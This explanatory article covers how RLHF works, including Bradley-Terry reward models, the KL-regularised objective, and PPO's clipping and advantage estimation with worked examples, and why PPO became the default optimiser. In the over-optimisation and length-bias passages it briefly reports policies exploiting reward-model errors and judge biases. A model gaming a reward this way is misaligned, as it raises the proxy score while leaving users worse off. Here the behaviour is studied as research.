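# Why PPO became the default optimiser in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how much the algorithm matters compared with data and base model

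## What does ChatGPT-style fine-tuning consist of?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, which could only continue a text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT, and then to make ChatGPT, released in November 2022. To train the language model on the second model's predictions, OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that improves a model in steps of limited size.

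PPO became the default algorithm for this kind of training, and researchers have argued ever since about how much of the result it explains. ChatGPT also drew on a lot of human writing and judgement, and it started from a base model, a network trained only to predict text. To compare the effects of the algorithm, the data and the base model, we need to know where each is used in training.

### From base model to reward model

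A base model is trained on a single task, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. Llama 3, for example, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Such a model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continuing a phrase about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of the same base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

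Fine-tuning begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains to imitate them, still by predicting the next token. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022).

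Writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the second stage collects preference data. Labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts yielded many times that number of comparisons. In a typical pair from Zeng and colleagues, someone asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it.

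A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

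Training then makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other. The formula then gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The loss never reaches zero in practice because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and a reward of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to that prompt.

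### The objective and its exact solution

In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, without human labels). The reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Without some restraint this goes wrong, for two separate reasons. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer. That holds even if the reward is perfect, and it destroys the variety of the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it trained on. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference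 model, and charge the policy for departing from it:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is calculated by dividing the policy's probability for an answer by the reference model's probability for the same answer, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model.

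This objective has an exact solution. For each possible answer to a prompt,

ideal probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and with control theory from the 2000s, and remarks that people working on language models largely rediscovered it.

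A small example shows how it behaves. Take a prompt with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

C is the best answer, but with β = 1 the ideal policy gives it only about one time in twenty. C's reward is two points higher than A's, which multiplies its odds against A by exp(2), about 7.4, but C started at a probability of only 1%. With β = 0.25 the multiplier is exp(8), nearly 3,000, and C becomes the most likely answer. A policy that always answered C would earn a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be log 100, about 4.6, so at β = 1 it would score −2.6. The unchanged reference model scores 0.31, and the ideal policy scores 0.45.

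The ideal policy depends on the reference model's probabilities and the reward model's scores, whichever algorithm is used for training. If the reference model had given C a probability of 0.10, at A's expense, the ideal policy at β = 1 would produce C 35% of the time instead of 5%. If flawed preference data had led the reward model to swap the scores of B and C, C's probability at β = 0.25 would fall from 0.64 to below 0.001.

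One can show in general why it doesn't. Rearranging the solution gives reward = β log(ideal / reference) + β log Z. Substitute this into the objective and the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

objective = β log Z − β × KL(policy, ideal policy)

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective means minimising the distance between the policy and the ideal policy. The base model and SFT determine the reference probabilities, the preference data determine the rewards, and the developer chooses β. Together these define the target. The algorithm affects only how close training gets to it, and how efficiently. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish defining a target from approximating it, and note that a project can fail at either.

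An algorithm is still necessary because Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10^51 possible answers of just ten tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of the objective. Much of the dispute is over whether other optimisers approximate it as well with less effort.

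### Why the algorithm can still matter

The algorithm may still matter. The argument above describes where training would end up if it ran to completion on a trustworthy reward, but real training stops before then and uses an unreliable reward.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing because the policy was exploiting that model's mistakes.

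An optimiser that gets closer to the ideal policy for a faulty reward can therefore leave users worse off than one that falls short. Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, it affected the gold score much as stopping earlier did, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. With no penalty (β = 0), the theoretical optimum is the collapsed policy that nobody wants. Everything useful in those runs happened before the policy reached that optimum, so the path it took mattered, and that path depends on the algorithm.

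How far a model can safely be optimised against a reward model depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Under that rule, when data are the bottleneck, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, and increasing the KL budget without adding data gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Their experiments used best-of-n sampling (draw n answers, keep the one the reward model scores highest) and a direct reweighting of the reference model's answers, not PPO, so the rule describes the limit set by the data more than how any particular training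 run behaves.

Methods also differ in which answers they learn from. PPO trains on answers generated by the current policy, whereas some alternatives, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train on a fixed set of answer pairs. The exact solution assumes a reward for every possible answer, but actual training uses only a tiny sample of them, and methods that sample different kinds of answers are exposed to different errors in the reward model.

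Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n sampling and found that PPO used far more KL to reach a given gold score, which makes it look inefficient. But when they plotted gold score against the score from the smaller reward model, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. Which method looks better therefore depends partly on what is held equal, and KL is a poor measure for comparing methods.

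### How researchers test the question

The cleanest evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component and holds the rest fixed. To isolate PPO's effect, one would start two runs from the same SFT model, with the same reward model and prompts, and change only the algorithm. Even then, an algorithm can lose just because it was badly tuned. In a replication, a second team rebuilds a published recipe with its own code and often its own data. Success shows that no undisclosed ingredient was necessary, but failure is hard to interpret because it has many possible causes. Lambert describes published results in this field as often noisy and hard to reproduce in other settings, and advises reading several papers on a topic before believing any one of them.

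Comparisons of released models are the most plentiful evidence but the hardest to interpret, because two companies' models usually differ in base model, data and algorithm at once. Occasionally a developer changes fewer of these between versions. Lambert reports that when the Allen Institute for AI updated its small OLMoE Instruct model, leaving most of the pretraining unchanged, the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. This is good evidence that the later stages of training matter, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from new data or a new algorithm.

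For open-ended answers, the usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's answer to another's. A win rate of 50% is a tie. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). The same InstructGPT model won only 71% of comparisons when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. A win rate also counts a slight preference the same as an overwhelming one, so 85% does not mean that the answers were 85% better. Both figures compare the whole fine-tuning recipe with none of it, so they do not isolate PPO's contribution.

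Judges have biases, such as a preference for longer answers. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the model was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Many evaluations now use another language model as the judge, which is cheap and fast but does not remove the problem. If the judge and the reward model both score longer answers higher, a policy can raise its win rate by writing more, and an algorithm that exploits this bias more will seem better.

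### Rewards from automatic checks

Much recent work on these algorithms uses no human judgement in the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert and colleagues named in their late-2024 work on Tülu 3, a program checks whether a maths answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. The objective can keep the same form. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the relative odds among correct answers unchanged.

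RLVR has no learned reward model, which removes the main reason to stop training early. A check can still be incomplete, but a fluent wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't pass. Long, hard optimisation therefore makes more sense in RLVR than in RLHF, and an algorithm that excels at it may have no advantage when the reward is a fallible guess at what people like. A single model can also be trained with both methods. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made RLVR famous, went through a long phase of training on checkable problems and then a final round that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models of human preference.

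## How does PPO train a language model?

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Some parts of PPO seem arbitrary when it is used to train a language model, but make more sense as solutions to problems in training robots.

### Why the size of a step matters

PPO is a policy-gradient method. Such a method lets the policy act for a while, records the rewards, and works out an advantage for each action: how much better it turned out than expected beforehand. It then adjusts the network's parameters so that actions with positive advantages become more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. The parameters move in the direction

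average of [ advantage × ∇ log π(action | situation) ]

where π is the probability the policy gives the action, and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that raises this probability fastest.

The formula gives the direction of an update but not its size. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, note that a small enough update is sure to help, but the mathematics doesn't indicate how small. In supervised learning, an oversized update does limited damage because the next batch comes from the same fixed dataset and can undo it. A robot learning to walk, however, collects its training data by following its current policy. If a bad update leaves it unable to stand, the next batch records a robot lying on the floor, which contains little information about walking.

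Training also required a lot of fresh data. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) taught simulated two-legged robots to run and to stand up, which took the equivalent of one or two weeks of real-time experience. The basic method takes one gradient step on each batch and then discards it, because the formula holds only for actions that the current policy chose. Taking many steps on each batch would get more use out of the data, but in practice it often made the policy much worse.

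Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, dealt with both problems. To reuse old data, it weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If an action's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.26, the new policy would choose it 1.3 times as often, so it counts 1.3 times as much. This correction is reliable only while the two policies are similar, so TRPO puts a hard limit on the average KL divergence between them. The theory behind TRPO recommended a penalty instead of a limit, with a weight of 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, which values a reward one step later at 99% of an immediate one, that multiplier is almost 40,000, and the policy would barely change.

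The hard limit works better, but each step takes a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes how TRPO approximates the objective with a linear function and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, solves a large system of linear equations to find the direction of the step, then shrinks the step until the limit holds. TRPO also doesn't work with dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) or with a single network that serves as both policy and value function.

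PPO replaces all this with a modified objective that ordinary gradient methods can maximise. The modification, called clipping, takes a few lines of code. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared it with alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 at its best setting, while penalties on the KL divergence between the new and old policies reached at most 0.74. Reusing data with no limit on how much the policy could change averaged −0.39, though the average was negative only because of one task, a running "half cheetah". Some limit was therefore essential on these tasks, but the policies were tiny networks that started from random behaviour. A fine-tuned language model starts out competent, and Lambert argues that limits on step size matter far less there.

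### One round, step by step

When PPO trains a language model, an action is the choice of one token, the situation is the prompt plus the text the policy has written so far, and an episode is one complete answer.

At the start of each round, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the program stores the probability of each generated token. Two typical projects, *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing RLHF methods with simulated feedback, and *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), both used 512 answers per round. The reward model then gives each answer one score. Reward models give unpredictable scores to answers cut off by the length limit, so Lambert suggests scoring only the answers that end naturally and penalising the rest.

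Next comes the KL penalty. For a single answer it is β times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract it from the answer's score. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. PPO implementations, including Ouyang and colleagues' for InstructGPT, charge each token its own term and add the reward model's score at the last token. Here is a three-token answer with a score of 1.00 and β = 0.05:

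| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Reference model's probability | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| KL term | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Score | | | 1.00 |
| Reward for the token | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The second token gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. The policy is still 2.8 times as likely as the reference model to write the whole three-token answer, so the net penalty is 0.05.

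Nearly all the reward arrives at the last token, even if an earlier one made the answer good. PPO therefore uses a second trained network, the value model or critic, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come, after KL penalties. Developers usually start it as a copy of the reward model and train it throughout the run to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the reward that followed. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, point out that this copy is an imperfect start because reward models are trained to score complete answers, while a value model has to score partial ones. In their experiments, starting from the SFT model instead gave similar results, but training the value model before PPO began made the run more stable.

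Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.9 before the third. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from the 2015 work on running robots, first computes how far each token changed the outlook:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here rₜ is the reward for token t, Vₜ is the prediction before it and Vₜ₊₁ the prediction after it, which is zero once the answer has ended. Developers of language models almost always set γ to 1, because the reward model judges the answer as a whole and there is no reason to value some tokens less for their position. For the first token, δ = −0.02 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.08. The other two come to 0.31 and 0.06. The advantage then adds the later changes, with shrinking weights:

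Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

| Advantage | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| λ = 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out. Each token's advantage is the total reward from that token onwards minus the value model's prediction, so the first token gets 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. A poor value model doesn't bias the gradient, but the estimate is noisy because the first token gets credit or blame for everything that happens to follow it.

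With λ = 0, only the immediate change in the prediction counts. The second token gets most of the credit because the prediction rose from 0.6 to 0.9 after the policy wrote it. This estimate is much less noisy, but any error in the value model carries over directly into the advantage. In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues consider bias more serious than noise, because more samples can average out noise but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy however many samples there are.

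Ivison (2025), in the lecture *“Modern” RL for LMs*, gives λ = 0.95 as the usual choice for language models. At that value the weight shrinks by 5% with every token, so a change 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size. Early tokens in a long answer therefore get their credit almost entirely from the value model's estimates. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's work on answering questions with a web browser, avoided this by using the value model only as a baseline to subtract, which amounts to λ = 1.

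Many implementations then standardise the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, which can change their sign. If the batch average were 0.2, the third token's advantage of 0.06 would become negative, and training would make that token less likely even though it did slightly better than predicted. *AlpacaFarm* reports that standardising within small sub-batches made training unstable, so its developers standardised across all 512 answers.

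Only now does the policy change. For each token, PPO takes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and maximises

average over tokens of min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

The second token in the example had a probability of 0.20 and an advantage of 0.37. If the first few gradient steps raise its probability to 0.26, the ratio is 1.3, so the unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.37 = 0.481 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.37 = 0.444. PPO uses the smaller term, which stays at 0.444 even if the probability rises further. Its gradient is therefore zero, so it stops pushing the token's probability up.

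If the advantage had been −0.37, the two terms would be −0.481 and −0.444. The smaller is now the unclipped term, −0.481. It still depends on the token's probability, so the correction applies in full and pushes that probability back down. A token's probability does sometimes rise when it should have fallen, because all tokens share the same parameters and a step that improves one token can change the probability of another.

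| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | pushed up | no push |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | pushed up | pushed down |
| Above 1.2 | no push | pushed down |

Clipping doesn't keep the ratio within this range. In the example, nothing pulls the probability back from 0.26 to 0.24, where the ratio would be 1.2, and steps taken for other tokens could raise it further.

The formula's "average over tokens" can also be computed in more than one way. Some implementations average within each answer first and then across answers. In a batch with a four-token answer and a seven-token answer, each token has a weight of 1/4 in the short answer and 1/7 in the long one. Others weight every token equally, which gives long answers more influence. Lambert warns that averaging within each answer can subtly bias how long the model's answers become.

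How much clipping affects training depends on how many gradient steps the developer takes before collecting new answers. *AlpacaFarm* went through its 512 answers twice in batches of 256, for four steps. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* went through 512 answers four times in batches of 32, for 64 steps. At the first step every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and PPO makes the same update as the basic policy-gradient method. After the last step, the updated policy writes a new set of answers and the next round starts.

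### Clipping and the KL penalty

PPO training restrains the language model, or policy, in two ways that are easy to confuse. Clipping discourages the policy from moving far from the version that generated the current batch, because the batch's answers become unreliable evidence once the policy has changed. The KL penalty discourages it from moving far from a fixed reference model, to guard against errors in the reward model.

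Clipping can't replace the penalty, because it only limits how far the policy moves from where it started each round. A token's probability can rise by 20% per round without leaving the permitted range, which takes it from 0.01 to 0.06 in ten rounds and to 0.38 in twenty. *AlpacaFarm*'s runs lasted 390 rounds. The penalty, in turn, does little to limit change within a single round. With β = 0.05, doubling a token's probability relative to the reference model adds a penalty of 0.035, which is small compared with a one-point difference in the reward model's score.

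Two different KL penalties have a weight called β, which adds to the confusion. The PPO paper also tested a penalty on the distance from the previous policy. After each round, the program halved β if the policy had moved too little and doubled it if the policy had moved too much. Ziegler and colleagues penalised the distance from the original language model instead. They also adjusted β automatically, by at most 2% at a time, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes drifted by quite different amounts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which fixes β at 0.05, mentions that most recent implementations have dropped the adaptive controller of the "original PPO algorithm", but doesn't mention that the original controller used the distance from the previous policy.

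The right β depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, lowering β to 0.0325 improved runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model but not runs with smaller ones. This would make sense if a better reward model stays accurate further from the reference model. *AlpacaFarm* settled on 0.02 with human preference data and 0.002 with simulated data. These values are hard to compare across projects because each reward model has its own scale.

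Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence on which restraint matters more in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with a basic version of PPO. The reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers any better, and the answers grew longer and more uniform. They then tried several remedies, including rescaling the rewards and capping the advantages. All of these could make training converge, but only a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output kept it stable for long. They recommended the KL penalty because it was less sensitive to its settings. However, they also report that Anthropic used a penalty weight of only 0.001 and found no significant effect. Their runs used a subset of their data and stopped early, and they aimed for stability more than the best final model. The result therefore supports using a KL penalty in a similar set-up but doesn't show how large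 it should be.

Some PPO runs have no effective clipping or no KL penalty, so two runs may have no restraint in common. Lambert notes that many developers take only one gradient step per batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping never acts. The Tülu 3 team, for example, made four passes over each batch for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. Ivison reports that developers now often remove the KL penalty, a trend that Lambert connects with the move to verifiable rewards.

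Ouyang and colleagues added a third influence for InstructGPT by also training the policy to predict text from GPT-3's original training data alongside the PPO updates. They did this because PPO alone had made the policy worse on some public language benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar decline on a Chinese exam benchmark, and the same method reduced it.

### Four models in memory

A PPO run has to keep four language models in memory at once. It trains the policy and the value model and keeps the reference model and the reward model frozen. Zheng and colleagues used models of about 7 billion parameters each on machines with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, and still needed memory-saving techniques.

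A frozen model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes of memory, at two bytes per parameter. Training a model also requires memory for its gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which in a common set-up brings the total to 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes. PPO trains two of its four models and keeps the other two frozen, so together they need about 250 gigabytes, compared with 112 for supervised fine-tuning of the same policy. Neither figure includes the working memory for the text itself.

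For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues saved a lot of computation by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model with policies of every size and initialising the value model from it. They had also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a value model. The value model used to assign credit to the largest InstructGPT's tokens was therefore about one twenty-ninth the size of InstructGPT itself. Another option, which the original PPO paper allows for, is to have one network produce both the token probabilities and the value predictions. OpenAI used separate networks in *WebGPT* for simplicity, though its researchers considered sharing one promising.

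The most direct way to save memory is to drop the value model, which in the 7-billion-parameter example would reduce the total from about 250 gigabytes to 140. Lambert lists this as one of two supposed benefits of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a later relative of PPO that instead compares several answers to the same prompt. The other is that GRPO avoids training a value model from a language model, for which researchers have no established best practice.

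## Why was PPO chosen, and who still uses it?

Researchers were using reinforcement learning to train text generators without a value model years before GRPO, and before anyone used PPO on a language model. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) introduced a method based on REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, which raises the probability of an output in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. A captioning model samples one caption for an image, then writes a second by choosing the likeliest word at each step, as it would in normal use. The second caption's score is the baseline. If the sampled caption scores 1.1 on an automatic metric and the second scores 0.9, training makes every word of the sampled caption more likely, with a weight of 0.2. If the scores were reversed, training would make those words less likely. Computing the baseline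 requires one extra pass through the model, but nobody has to train a network to predict rewards.

According to Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, self-critical sequence training became the standard way to train captioning models, and researchers also applied it to summarisation, reading comprehension and speech recognition. Luo got better results without extra computation by using the average score of other captions sampled for the same image as the baseline. Much of this work optimised automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts overlaps with a human-written summary, instead of human judgements. But the method would work with any score for a finished text, including one from a reward model. Ziegler and colleagues, who first used PPO to train a language model on human preferences, cite some of this literature, so they probably knew they could use this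 method.

### Three algorithms before PPO

The researchers who developed RLHF came from games and robotics, and they changed algorithms often. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare video clips one or two seconds long, trained a reward model on the answers, and used it to teach Atari games and simulated robot movements. They wrote that once the reward model exists, any reinforcement learning algorithm that suits the domain will do. They preferred policy-gradient methods because the reward model kept changing as new comparisons came in, and they wanted an algorithm that could cope with those changes.

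"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" appeared in June 2017, a month before the PPO paper. It used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method with a value model but no clipping, for Atari games, and TRPO, PPO's predecessor, for simulated robots. It kept settings that already worked on ordinary tasks and adjusted only TRPO's exploration bonus, because TRPO's limit on step size might otherwise leave it exploring too little when the reward changed.

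The follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), used DQN, although PPO was available by then. DQN learns to estimate the value of each possible action from stored experience, and is not a policy-gradient method. Trained with human demonstrations and a reward model learned from human preferences, the DQN agent beat pure imitation on seven of nine Atari games. Leike, Legg and Amodei worked on both papers, so they had now used three algorithms for human feedback, none of them PPO.

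### How PPO reached language models

In September 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used PPO without explaining why. They took the PPO2 implementation from OpenAI's code library, made four passes over each batch, and left the settings they didn't list at their defaults. Their KL penalty came from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, who had used a modified form of Q-learning, the family that includes DQN. The penalty and PPO therefore had separate origins, though later accounts often present them as a single method.

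Ziegler and colleagues checked how well PPO was optimising by training a smaller model on a test task where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They estimated what the ideal policy would earn by sampling many continuations and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, the number they used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of that ideal. Longer training closed most of the gap, but they didn't run REINFORCE or A2C on the same task to see whether either would close it sooner.

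OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) doesn't mention PPO when describing what went wrong in the project. It names data quality as the limiting factor and discusses the difficulty of collecting labels during training, the ambiguity of the labelling tasks, and a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English while learning to produce the content that labellers were told to rate lowest.

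A year later Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept PPO but separated the policy and the value model, which Ziegler and colleagues had combined in one network. They did this because updates to the value model could damage the pretrained policy early in training. In their tests, separate networks earned clearly higher rewards. Separation also let them start the value model as a copy of the reward model. However, it increased memory use, because PPO training now needed four language models instead of three.

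Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they used PPO for InstructGPT "once again following" Stiennon and colleagues, and gave no further reason. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it also named PPO and said the methods were the same as InstructGPT's apart from slight differences in data collection.

Anthropic had adopted the recipe by then. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also followed Stiennon and colleagues, but they did give a reason for using PPO: "to stabilize RL training". They didn't test whether another algorithm would have been less stable. Some of their PPO runs, mostly with smaller models, still became unstable, and they had to stop them early. They suspected the data, because 52-billion-parameter models had written nearly all the answers used to train the reward models.

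These four papers established PPO as the standard algorithm for RLHF, and each compared its PPO-trained models with something:

| Paper | Main comparisons |
|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | The original model, supervised fine-tuning, copying an article's first three sentences, the estimated ideal policy |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, human-written summaries, best-of-n sampling |
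| Ouyang and colleagues | SFT, GPT-3 with and without examples in its prompt, GPT-3 fine-tuned on public instruction datasets |
| Bai and colleagues | The starting model, snapshots from different points in training |

PPO became the default for language models without a published head-to-head test against the obvious alternative reinforcement learning algorithms. The closest comparison was with best-of-n sampling, which searches for good answers without training the policy. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers judged it about as good as PPO at the same average reward.

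The compute required may partly explain the lack of a comparison between PPO and other algorithms. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO, and testing a second algorithm at that scale might have needed as many again. But they also had a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and Ziegler and colleagues had run experiments on one with 124 million parameters, so a small comparison was feasible. It seems more likely that nobody thought the question important enough to run one.

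### Was PPO technically necessary?

DeepMind's work from the same period suggests that PPO wasn't essential. In March 2022, the month of the InstructGPT paper, DeepMind published GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations from web pages. In September it published Sparrow, a dialogue assistant trained on human preferences and on judgements about whether it had broken specific rules. Both teams used A2C, which Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari. The Sparrow team described A2C as equivalent to REINFORCE with a baseline. They had also tried V-MPO, a more elaborate algorithm, but it needed more compute and brought no significant improvement.

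The two DeepMind projects show that a capable team could train a large language model on human preferences without PPO. They do not show that A2C is as good as PPO, because the models, data and tasks all differed from OpenAI's. Geoffrey Irving worked on Ziegler and colleagues' PPO experiments at OpenAI and later on both DeepMind projects. If his experience with PPO had convinced him that language models needed it, there would probably be some sign of that in his work at DeepMind. Each team seems instead to have used what was available in its own laboratory.

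There is still a reasonable technical case for PPO. In *Lecture 3* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert gives the usual argument that PPO is about as stable as TRPO, needs much less computation, and can take several steps on each batch. Reusing a batch is attractive because generating text with a large model is slow. But Lambert gave this explanation to students long after PPO was chosen. Apart from Bai and colleagues' remark about stability, the argument doesn't appear in any of the four papers.

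Christiano and colleagues wrote that they chose policy gradients because the reward model changed during training, but this reason mostly stopped applying. In their main summarisation runs, Ziegler and colleagues still retrained the reward model 19 times during PPO. Stiennon and colleagues later collected labels in large batches instead, and trained each policy against a finished reward model. Even when the reason applied, it supported policy gradients in general, not PPO over A2C.

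Text generation is also a simpler problem than the ones PPO's inventors had in mind. A robot's actions have partly unpredictable effects on its surroundings, whereas a language model's choice of token only adds that token to the text, and the reward model scores the complete answer. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", meaning that the learner makes one choice, receives one reward and starts afresh. This description treats the whole answer as a single action, which naturally suits a method that compares complete answers. PPO's value model instead treats every token as an action, which may help in assigning credit to individual tokens. In 2022 nobody had published experiments testing whether it helps enough to justify the extra computation.

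### Habit, code and people

PPO had a strong reputation by the time Ziegler and colleagues started, especially at OpenAI. When OpenAI announced the algorithm in July 2017, it wrote that PPO had become its default for reinforcement learning because it was easy to use and performed well. In 2018 OpenAI used a scaled-up version to train OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2. PPO was therefore the obvious choice for an OpenAI researcher who needed a reinforcement learning algorithm in 2019.

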